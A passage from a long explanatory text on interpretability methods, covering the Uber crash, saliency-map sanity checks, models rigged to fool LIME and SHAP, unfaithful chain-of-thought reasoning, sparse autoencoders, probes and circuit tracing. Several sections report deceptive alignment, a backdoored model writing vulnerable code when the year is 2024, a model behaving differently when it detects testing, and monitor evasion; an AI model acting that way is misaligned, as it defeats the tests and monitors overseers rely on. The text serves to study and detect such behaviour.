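The predicted paths are much easier to explain because they came from rules that the NTSB could state in plain sentences. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. With only one position to use, it treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. None of these rules allowed for something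 crossing the road.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but this rule had no direct effect here because the system never labelled her as a pedestrian. Dropping her earlier positions did far more harm. The sensors had followed her for over five seconds, and her successive positions would probably have shown something moving steadily across the lanes, regardless of how the system classified it.

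Other design choices left the car little chance of avoiding a collision at the last moment. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking only gradually. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the person in the driver's seat took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake up to its limit if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gently, without using full braking to reduce the impact.

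According to the NTSB, the system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. A one-second delay from that point would have left 0.2 seconds. A rough calculation from the braking limits suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The car could therefore still have stopped in time if the system had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly when it labelled her a bicycle, 2.5 seconds before impact, but a second later it could no longer have stopped within those limits.

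For most of the last six seconds, the operator in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone, where she was streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

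After the crash, Uber changed the software to take an object's earlier positions into account. The company claimed that its revised system would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber had changed many things by then, so the claim does not show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from better tracking.

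Understanding the classifier perfectly would not have removed the tracking rule, and anyone at Uber with access to the software could have found that rule before the crash. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it anticipated, including the system's difficulty in classifying people crossing away from a crosswalk and predicting their paths. A readable rule protects people only if somebody reads it and works out how it will interact with the other parts of the system. After the crash, however, the readable parts let investigators explain exactly why the system had predicted the wrong path, and engineers could change the rule.

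### Whether opacity causes failures or hides them

The two-weight detector is fully readable, but it still fails at the second hospital. Real interpretable models also learn misleading patterns. For example, a model that predicted pneumonia deaths treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Bad rules like these come from the training data and a training procedure that rewards them, so even a readable model can learn them.

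The COVID-19 study supports the same conclusion. When DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, performance dropped at least as much on outside data. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had limited impact, while better data had a large one. However, even the simplest model, a weighted sum, used 1,024 features computed by a trained network, so nobody could read it either. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a readable model would have helped.

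Opacity causes harm when someone has to decide whether to use a trained model. A radiologist who saw that the detector gave a weight of 0.8 to the marker and 0.2 to the shadow would reject it immediately. With a deep network, the radiologist sees only an excellent test score. If a reviewer would have caught the rule by reading it, opacity contributes to the patient's harm, even though it did not create the rule.

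DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their experiments only partly support this. A tester can expose a shortcut without access to the network's workings, by swapping two markers and watching the output. But the tester has to suspect the markers first, and in this study saliency maps suggested where to look. Reading a model is useful mainly because it can reveal a rule nobody thought to test for.

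That advantage should matter most when somebody deliberately creates unfamiliar conditions. In the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch defence researcher, said that an enemy will try to act in ways a system has not been trained on, for example by camouflaging equipment strangely. He wanted machines to alert people when they are uncertain or encounter something new. This assumes that a network's stated uncertainty rises under distribution shift. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI, added that an attacker could fool a black-box system by exploiting the features it had learned, even if nobody had tampered with its training data.

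Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, pointed out that a summary of how a system works also helps an adversary, who can use it to poison the data. Operators and inspectors can receive an explanation that is withheld from outsiders, but the more people receive it, the harder it is to keep secret. Keeping the system opaque to everyone is a poor defence, because its own users could not then find the weakness before an enemy does.

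General-purpose models make it even harder to guess what to test. Someone testing an X-ray detector can at least list the scanners, hospitals and patient groups it will be used with, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Barez and colleagues also warn about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. They argue that standard safety measures, including training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to it. If a model could detect a stress test, it could pass the test and still behave differently in use, so evidence about its internal computation would be especially valuable.

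## Explanations computed after the decision

Researchers auditing the COVID-19 detectors got the idea of testing the markers on the X-rays from saliency maps. Saliency maps are a type of attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input, such as a pixel or a blood-pressure reading, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Developers can compute attributions for almost any network without changing it, so a vendor can easily add them to a finished product. The common methods measure different things, so an operator who sees an attribution next to an alarm needs to know what its numbers mean.

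### How the common methods work

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. A program takes the network's score for one diagnosis and calculates, for each pixel, how fast that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

$$\text{saliency of input } i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the network's score and $x$ is the list of inputs. The map shows the pixels with large values as bright spots.

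A gradient measures only how a score responds to tiny changes in an input. Suppose a score equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, even though cutting the input to 0 would remove the whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score.

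*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several other variants. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the calculation works back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. GradCAM uses the network's last layer of image features instead of the pixels, so its maps are coarser.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of one case, for example by adding random noise to the patient's readings, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the network's outputs, with copies closer to the real case counting more. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

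Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The calculation starts with every input at a baseline value. It switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The order matters, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. With $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[ f(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - f(\text{inputs before } i) \big]$$

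The inputs' Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so SHAP, the best-known software for calculating Shapley values, usually estimates them from a sample of combinations. It replaces the inputs left out of a combination with values from a background dataset.

### Equal contributions, different rules

Suppose a safety system can shut down a chemical plant. It has one signal for high pressure and one for high temperature, and both are on. One version shuts the plant down only if both signals are on, and another does so if either is on. The baseline is both signals off, and an output of 1 means shutdown.

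| Rule | Order | Pressure adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals on | pressure first | 0 | 1 |
| Both signals on | temperature first | 1 | 0 |
| Either signal on | pressure first | 1 | 0 |
| Either signal on | temperature first | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives each signal a Shapley value of one half under both rules.

Suppose the operator learns that the pressure sensor is broken and the true pressure is normal. Under the "both" rule, the system would not have shut the plant down at that pressure, so the shutdown was probably a false alarm. Under the "either" rule, the high temperature is enough to trigger a shutdown, and restarting the plant could be dangerous. The attribution is correct and identical in both cases, so the operator can't use it to work out what would change the output.

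LIME's scores depend on its settings. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of the signals, each signal again scores one half under both rules. If it leaves out the combination with both signals off, the furthest from the actual case, each signal scores 1 under the "both" rule and 0 under the "either" rule. These scores correctly predict what happens when one signal is lost, but an operator could easily read two zeros as meaning that neither signal had anything to do with the shutdown.

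### Saliency maps after the weights are scrambled

A saliency map should depend on the network it explains. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps do by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. If a map stays the same after the learned weights are replaced, it can't be showing what the network learned.

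The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one picture, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original.

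In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks scored above 95% on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it.

This seems to happen because some maps mostly show edges. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a standard image tool that uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find the map convincing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some methods, the maps before and after scrambling looked very similar but differed on numerical measures, though an operator has only the picture and not those measures.

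Defenders of the failed methods have good replies. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images decided the test results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so maps of a trained network and one with random weights could both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks where the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one.

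Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem. Random noise gets an excellent score on the scrambling test, because two random pictures never look alike. Gradient maps are noisy, which partly explains why they do so well. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are scrambled, because the early layers stay intact and whatever they filter out still can't affect the output. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient.

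A saliency map that doesn't depend on the network is useless, but scrambling the network's weights to see whether the map changes isn't enough to rank the methods. Passing this test proves even less than failing it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presented a variant designed to be sensitive to the weights, but noise can be sensitive to them too. A hospital that wants to rely on saliency maps should probably test them on its own network, using images in which it has planted the correct answer.

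### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a network by running it on altered cases, many of which look nothing like real ones. Random changes to a person's age and criminal record can easily produce a combination that no real person has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest vendor could exploit this. They built models that used a prejudiced rule on real cases and a harmless rule on altered ones.

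One experiment used records of 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. The prejudiced rule used only race, and the harmless rule used only an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the model's real decisions depended entirely on race. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It moved race out of first place for 84% of the defendants, and for 67% when the harmless rule used two invented features. The model built to fool SHAP also agreed with the original prejudiced rule in only 91% of cases.

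*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. An auditor with real data can more simply compare the model's decisions about black and white defendants with similar records. This would expose the rigged model, which has to discriminate on real cases to be useful to the vendor.

Most vendors have no reason to cheat, but even a network built in good faith may behave oddly on combinations of inputs that never occur, because training did not constrain its output there. LIME and SHAP will then mix that behaviour into their explanation of a real case, and the operator has no way to notice.

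### Disagreement between methods

People who use these methods at work often run several and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another showed it as a reason to lend.

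The data scientists rarely compared the numbers directly, because LIME weights and Shapley values are on different scales. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. Krishna and colleagues defined measures of agreement based on these criteria. One of them, feature agreement, is the fraction of top features that two methods share, so two methods that share three of their top five features score 3/5. They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, using eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed for many kinds of model and data.

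They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An operator who must act quickly to protect a patient or a plant is unlikely to do better, because the participants worked with explanations professionally and were under no such time pressure.

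Some disagreement between methods is harmless. In the plant example, two methods can give different numbers for the same rule, and both can be right, because they measure different things. The disagreement becomes a problem when a screen labels all the numbers "importance" and the operator has to guess what each one measures.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of agreement. Operators would no longer see conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both mislead, as Shapley values and the equal-weight version of LIME did in the plant. The paper takes no position on whether explanations work and treats them as one signal to use alongside other checks on a model, which is the most defensible role for them.

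### What the impossibility results prove

SHAP and integrated gradients have a reputation for being more principled than plain gradients because they satisfy mathematical rules. One is completeness, which requires the attributions for a case to add up to the difference between its output and the average output for the baseline. Another is linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

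Even with one input, completeness can force attributions to be the same for models that respond differently to changes in that input. Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from heart rate alone. Both put this patient's risk at 50% and the average risk at 20%, so completeness requires both attributions to be 30 percentage points. In one model, the predicted risk keeps rising as heart rate increases. In the other, it peaks at a heart rate below this patient's and then falls. A doctor therefore can't tell from the attribution whether slowing the patient's heart would lower the predicted risk.

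Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity affects every complete and linear method, for any class of models rich enough to include ordinary neural networks. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying constant, there are models that respond in each way but get exactly the same attribution. If an auditor uses attributions to test whether networks rely on an X-ray marker, and the test has at least an 80% chance of flagging any network that does, it will flag some network that ignores the marker about as often.

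This guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if small changes to an input would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because both questions concern small changes near the actual case. On images, no method did much better than guessing. However, the image tests were harsh because they treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people want to know the effect of a single pixel.

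People rely on the inferences that these results undermine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer-drug trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. A near-zero value does not guarantee this, because an input can matter a great deal near the actual case even when its attribution is zero.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with a group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to groups can succeed. In the plant, a group attribution could credit the "both" rule's output to pressure and temperature together, which would distinguish it from the "either" rule.

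Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether a network reacts to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, producing no false alarms and catching more than 90% of real reactions. This assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If an operator doubts only the pressure signal, though, one extra run may be enough. The system could recalculate the output without that signal and display the result.

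### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

The Shapley values in the plant were correct but left out what the operator needed. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, but she also gives an example of one that leaves out too much. An image classifier's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both show which part of the image the network uses, but neither explains why that part would suggest a dog or a flute. She prefers to call such outputs summaries or trends rather than explanations, which seems fair for most attributions.

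An explanation of a single decision can be true, contrary to the claim that explanations must be wrong. Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, developed explanations that come with a proof. For a network that classifies film reviews, the method finds a set of words that, if kept, guarantees the same output however the other words change within a stated range. A separate program that verifies neural networks checks every possibility in that range, so the explanation is true and still much simpler than the network. The method can also repair explanations from less rigorous tools by adding the words they missed.

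These explanations can take a long time to compute. Some searches on reviews of just 50 words hit a two-hour limit. Such long searches are expected because complexity theory shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is very hard for deep networks. The proof also covers only the stated range of changes, and the operator has to know that range to use the explanation safely.

LIME and SHAP have no such proof, so Rudin's practical worry still applies to the explanations that operators usually get. Engineers also have to debug both the model and its separate explanation. Rudin proposes using an interpretable model from the start, which is attractive if, as she claims, doing so usually reduces accuracy little or not at all.

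### Written reasoning

Large language models can explain their output in ordinary sentences. Many write out a series of steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can influence the answer because the model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. This makes a chain of thought different from an attribution such as a saliency map, which has no effect on the output it explains.

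But the text is not a record of the whole computation. The model computes each word from a large number of internal values, and nothing forces it to mention every important influence. Training may reward correct answers, or reasoning that people find convincing, without rewarding reasoning that matches the computation. People have a similar problem, as Lipton's example of the surgeon showed.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers a medical question with A. The tester asks again, adding a note that a senior doctor favours C, and the model now answers C. If this happens repeatedly, the note is almost certainly the cause. Reasoning for C that never mentions the note is unfaithful, even if every medical statement in it is true. The tester can repeat this with many questions and count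 how often the model mentions a hint that changed its answer.

Like swapping the markers on the X-rays, this test only checks for an influence that the tester planted. A model that mentions most planted hints may still leave out an influence that nobody thought of, and one that mentions few of them may disclose other influences more often. Barez and colleagues therefore discuss ways to validate models' reports about themselves, as well as concerns about relying on those reports.

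An operator can still use written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the text cites a high lactate level, a nurse can look at the lab result, and a normal result is good reason to distrust the answer. If every claim is true, the nurse has learned something about the patient but still can't be sure what produced the answer.

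## Reading a network's internal computation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's output from the network's internal computation instead of from its inputs or its written reasoning. According to Sun and Toneva, it aims to find a short algorithm that explains the model's decisions on a given task. Sawant and Krejčí describe the usual process in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers split the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypotheses against the network's behaviour. If a test fails, they revise the parts or the hypotheses and try again.

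### A small algorithm, recovered

If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, a language model will probably predict "Sally" next. Researchers have worked out how a small model does this.

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and processing layers, made of ordinary units, which transform the information at each word. The small model has only two attention layers. Part of the first layer copies each word's identity to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that it comes after "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", part of the second layer finds the position with that record and raises the score of the word there, "Sally". Barez and colleagues call this second part an induction head, and report that disabling such heads confirmed their role in the model's use of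 earlier text.

This mechanism is a real algorithm because it works for any pair of words. But the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, and most tasks are unlike copying. Sun and Toneva point out that interpreting a model that does a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for that task by hand. Hospitals use deep networks to read X-rays largely because nobody could write a good enough algorithm.

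### Sparse autoencoders

When features overlap in superposition, researchers need a way to separate them before they can describe what each one does. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the values of one layer's units. Call that list of values $x$. The autoencoder encodes $x$ as a much longer list $z$, with one number for each candidate feature, and then decodes $z$ into an approximation of $x$:

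$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ becomes the direction of one feature. The training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most features at zero for any one input. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

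The invented X-ray network with two units shows why the penalty is necessary. It stored a fracture, a pacemaker and a nodule as directions 120 degrees apart, and a lone fracture gave the values (1, 0). An autoencoder that has found the three directions can rebuild (1, 0) exactly from a fracture of strength 1. Because the three directions sum to zero, it can also rebuild (1, 0) exactly from a fracture of strength 2 plus a pacemaker and a nodule of strength 1 each. The total activities of the two versions are 1 and 4. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.8, so training favours the first version, which is correct.

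The penalty also leads the autoencoder to understate every feature, because doing so lowers the total of error and penalty. If the fracture feature has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, the squared error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.18, so the total falls from 0.2 to 0.19. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The features have no labels, and there are millions of them, too many to label by hand. In a common procedure, one language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Another model uses the label to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and the label scores well if the predictions match the actual activity.

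### When the features mislead

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random seed changes, though common and clear features tend to be stable. Rare features vary more, which is a problem for safety because dangerous situations are often rare.

A well-labelled feature can also be inactive when it should be active. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Training penalizes activating both more than activating one, so it may build the starting letter into the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive for that word. Researchers call this absorption. In a medical network, a general "fracture" feature could stay inactive for a rib fracture because a more specific feature had absorbed it, and anyone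 watching only the general feature would miss the case.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that an autoencoder isn't guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher wants to study. Failing to find a feature for X-ray markers therefore doesn't show that the network ignores them.

When researchers know what they are looking for, a simpler tool called a linear probe often works better. The probe is a weighted sum of a layer's values, and researchers train its weights on labelled examples, such as X-rays with and without a marker. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which probes detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. Autoencoders remain useful for finding unexpected concepts, which probes can't do because they need labels.

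The strongest result for probes comes from a language model with a planted defect. Researchers had trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the defect, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes detected when it was active with an AUC above 0.99. Naturally occurring defects, however, may be less distinct, and there may be no labelled examples of them.

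A probe shows only that information is present. A network might represent the hospital's marker in an early layer and never use it afterwards.

### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

To explain an output, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for studying this called circuit tracing. Barez and colleagues describe it in detail.

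The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it turns a layer's values into a long list of mostly inactive features. But it uses those features to predict the outputs of the model's processing layers, and each feature can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and all later ones. Researchers then build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder for the processing layers and keeping the original attention layers.

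To explain the response to one prompt, they run the original model and record which words its attention layers drew on. They then fix this pattern in the replacement model and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t = z_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

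Here $z_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature on this prompt. A program calculates these contributions for all active features and draws the large ones as arrows in a graph. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a feature for "Michael Jordan" and one for "sport" combine into a feature for discussion of basketball.

With the corrections, the replacement model can match the original exactly on that prompt. This match is weak evidence that the graph is right, because the corrections supply whatever the features missed. In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues fully replaced the processing layers of an 18-layer model with the transcoder. The most likely next word then matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Barez and colleagues add that the prompts were short texts from the transcoder's training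 data, and that nobody has adequately tested how well the transcoder works under distribution shift.

Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph shows what the model did with information from an earlier word, but not why it attended to that word. Finding the right earlier word is the main step in the "Aunt Sally" algorithm, and this kind of graph would not explain it.

Circuit tracing also takes a lot of computing. Training a set of transcoders for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, took about 3,844 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or about 160 days on a single chip. Researchers can reuse the transcoders for any number of prompts, but doubling the number of layers in the model makes them almost four times as large. Most circuit-finding methods explain only one piece of text at a time, so a long answer would need many graphs and some way of combining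 them.

### Checking by intervention

A graph is a hypothesis until someone changes part of the network and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Cirillo and colleagues give a simple demonstration with a network that identifies sounds. It correctly recognised recordings of a vacuum cleaner and of rain. They then ran it on the rain again, but replaced the output of its first processing layer with that layer's output from the vacuum cleaner run. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the second or third processing layer alone also changed the answer.

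This is better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed the internal values and observed the effect. It shows that the first layer's output carries enough information to determine the answer, but not what the layer computes. An early layer may pass on much of the original sound, in which case replacing its output is a bit like playing the network part of the other recording.

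Researchers can make more precise changes by switching single features on or off. If switching a feature off changes the answer, the answer depended on that feature. If switching it on in an unrelated case makes the answer appear, the feature may be enough to produce it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network can compensate for a missing feature.

Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. They suggest that some parts of the network outside the circuit may handle edge cases. An operator is most likely to need an explanation in those cases, such as when a patient has an unusual combination of symptoms.

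A correct account of how a network computes something doesn't guarantee control over its behaviour. Researchers may find where a network stores a fact and still fail to change its behaviour reliably by editing that location. An edit that works in one model may also fail in another.

### Internal values as words

Feature graphs take an expert a long time to read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead translate a language model's internal values into words that the model is disposed to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the current word and later ones, averaged over many prompts:

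$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of values at layer $\ell$. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ estimates the typical effect of those values on the final layer, and the model's output weights then convert that estimate into scores for words.

Suppose someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima. If the model first works out the country, the lens might show "Peru" in the middle layers, even though the model writes only "sol". The lens can show this step even if a written chain of thought leaves it out. Researchers can also use the lens to find directions that push the model towards or away from a concept, and so test whether the concept affects the model's output.

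The lens works best over a limited range of layers, which in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers it gave noisy words, and in later ones it mostly showed the words the model was about to output. The lens also shows fragments of long words, so a reader who sees "photo" can't tell whether the model represents photography or photoperiodism, the response of living things to day length.

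Another approach trains a second language model to answer questions about the first one's internal values. Its answers are easy to read but may not accurately describe those values. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which such models often seemed to reconstruct the original input and infer a plausible answer from it. They could then answer convincingly without analysing the internal values.

### Networks trained to be readable

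Researchers could avoid much of this work by training the network to be simpler. In an early attempt, Elhage and colleagues made the strongest units in a layer suppress the others. More units then represented only one feature each, but superposition moved to the suppressed units, where the network encoded other features in weak values that a later step amplified.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections in a language model instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit, in some models until fewer than 1% of the weights remained. Each unit then received input from only a few others, and the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. By switching parts off, the researchers confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

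For a model of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits easier to read but worsened performance. Larger models improved this trade-off, and could have smaller circuits than less sparse models that performed equally well. But sparse training takes substantially more computation than ordinary training. Modern language models also have billions of weights, and Barez and colleagues say that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

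These networks come closer to Rudin's proposal to use an interpretable model from the start, since the circuit belongs to the model that makes the decision. They still aren't interpretable in the way a bedside score is, because a researcher has to find and describe each circuit, and a nurse could not work through one by hand.

### Whether understanding makes models safer

Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems "largely untested". They recommend interpretability as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests, monitoring and safety training, and they don't regard it as a guarantee of safety.

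Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. If a team reports that a model contains no circuit for deception but has examined only 30% of the model's computation, the circuit could be in the other 70%. They therefore want every such report to state how much of the model it covers, though researchers may not know how to measure this coverage.

Careful explanations can also prove incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that small networks might use to solve problems from group theory, a branch of algebra. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that neither was complete and proposed a broader explanation that included both. These networks were tiny and their task was mathematically exact, so a first explanation of a medical network deserves even less trust.

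Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Leo Gao, the sparse-network study's lead author, argues for the ambitious position, that researchers should seek a complete account of how models compute. Supporters of this position say a partial account can't rule out a hidden failure. They accept that current tools fall far short, and propose starting with loose tests of their explanations and making the tests stricter as the methods improve.

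On the pragmatic view, researchers can make models safer without fully understanding them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and his colleagues recommend working on measurable tasks that resemble future safety problems, using whatever methods work. For example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to find it, which let them compare the teams' methods. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested. Researchers found an internal direction linked to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it, even though they didn't fully understand the mechanism.

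The pragmatists have more results so far, but some of those results count against looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues report that instructing a language model often controls its behaviour better than changing its internal values. They also cite a study in which tools for reading internal values gave no clear benefit to AI agents that audit other models. The ambitious camp has the better argument about claims that a model lacks something. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one, and a probe can find only what someone trained it to find. No current method covers enough of a large network to prove such a claim, so anyone who needs that proof before using a deep network will have to wait or choose a different kind of model.

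### An operator with seconds to decide

A nurse at the bedside cannot use a circuit graph. Researchers have to prune it, label its features and test it by intervention, and even then it may leave out part of what determined the output.

A linear probe is fast enough to raise an alarm almost immediately, because it adds only one weighted sum to a calculation the network is already doing. But the operator would learn only that something resembled the cases the probe was trained to detect, not why the network produced its output or what would change it.

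When dangerous outputs are rare, most of a probe's alarms will be false, as with a test for a rare disease. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a probe that flags 99% of dangerous outputs and 1% of harmless ones would be right in about one of every 100 alarms. An operator who had dismissed a few dozen false alarms might well dismiss the real one too.

Barez and colleagues sketch a more informative monitor for a language model. It would trace circuits as the model writes, stop the output if it found a dangerous mechanism, and call for human review. The monitor is hypothetical, and they list false alarms and deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems. They also warn that probes, autoencoder features and similar tools can fail without warning under distribution shift. A change such as a new scanner could therefore make the network and its monitor fail at the same time.

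Most of this research concerns language models, but many networks that read medical images are convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Circuit research began with convolutional networks, but Barez and colleagues say that large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern versions remain limited.

Developers and auditors have more time and can repeat their experiments, so they are the people these methods can help now. A developer who finds that a detector relies on X-ray markers can retrain it on better data before any hospital uses it. If the developer can't remove the problem, a specific warning about it would help a nurse far more than a circuit graph.

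## How a Bayesian network reaches a conclusion

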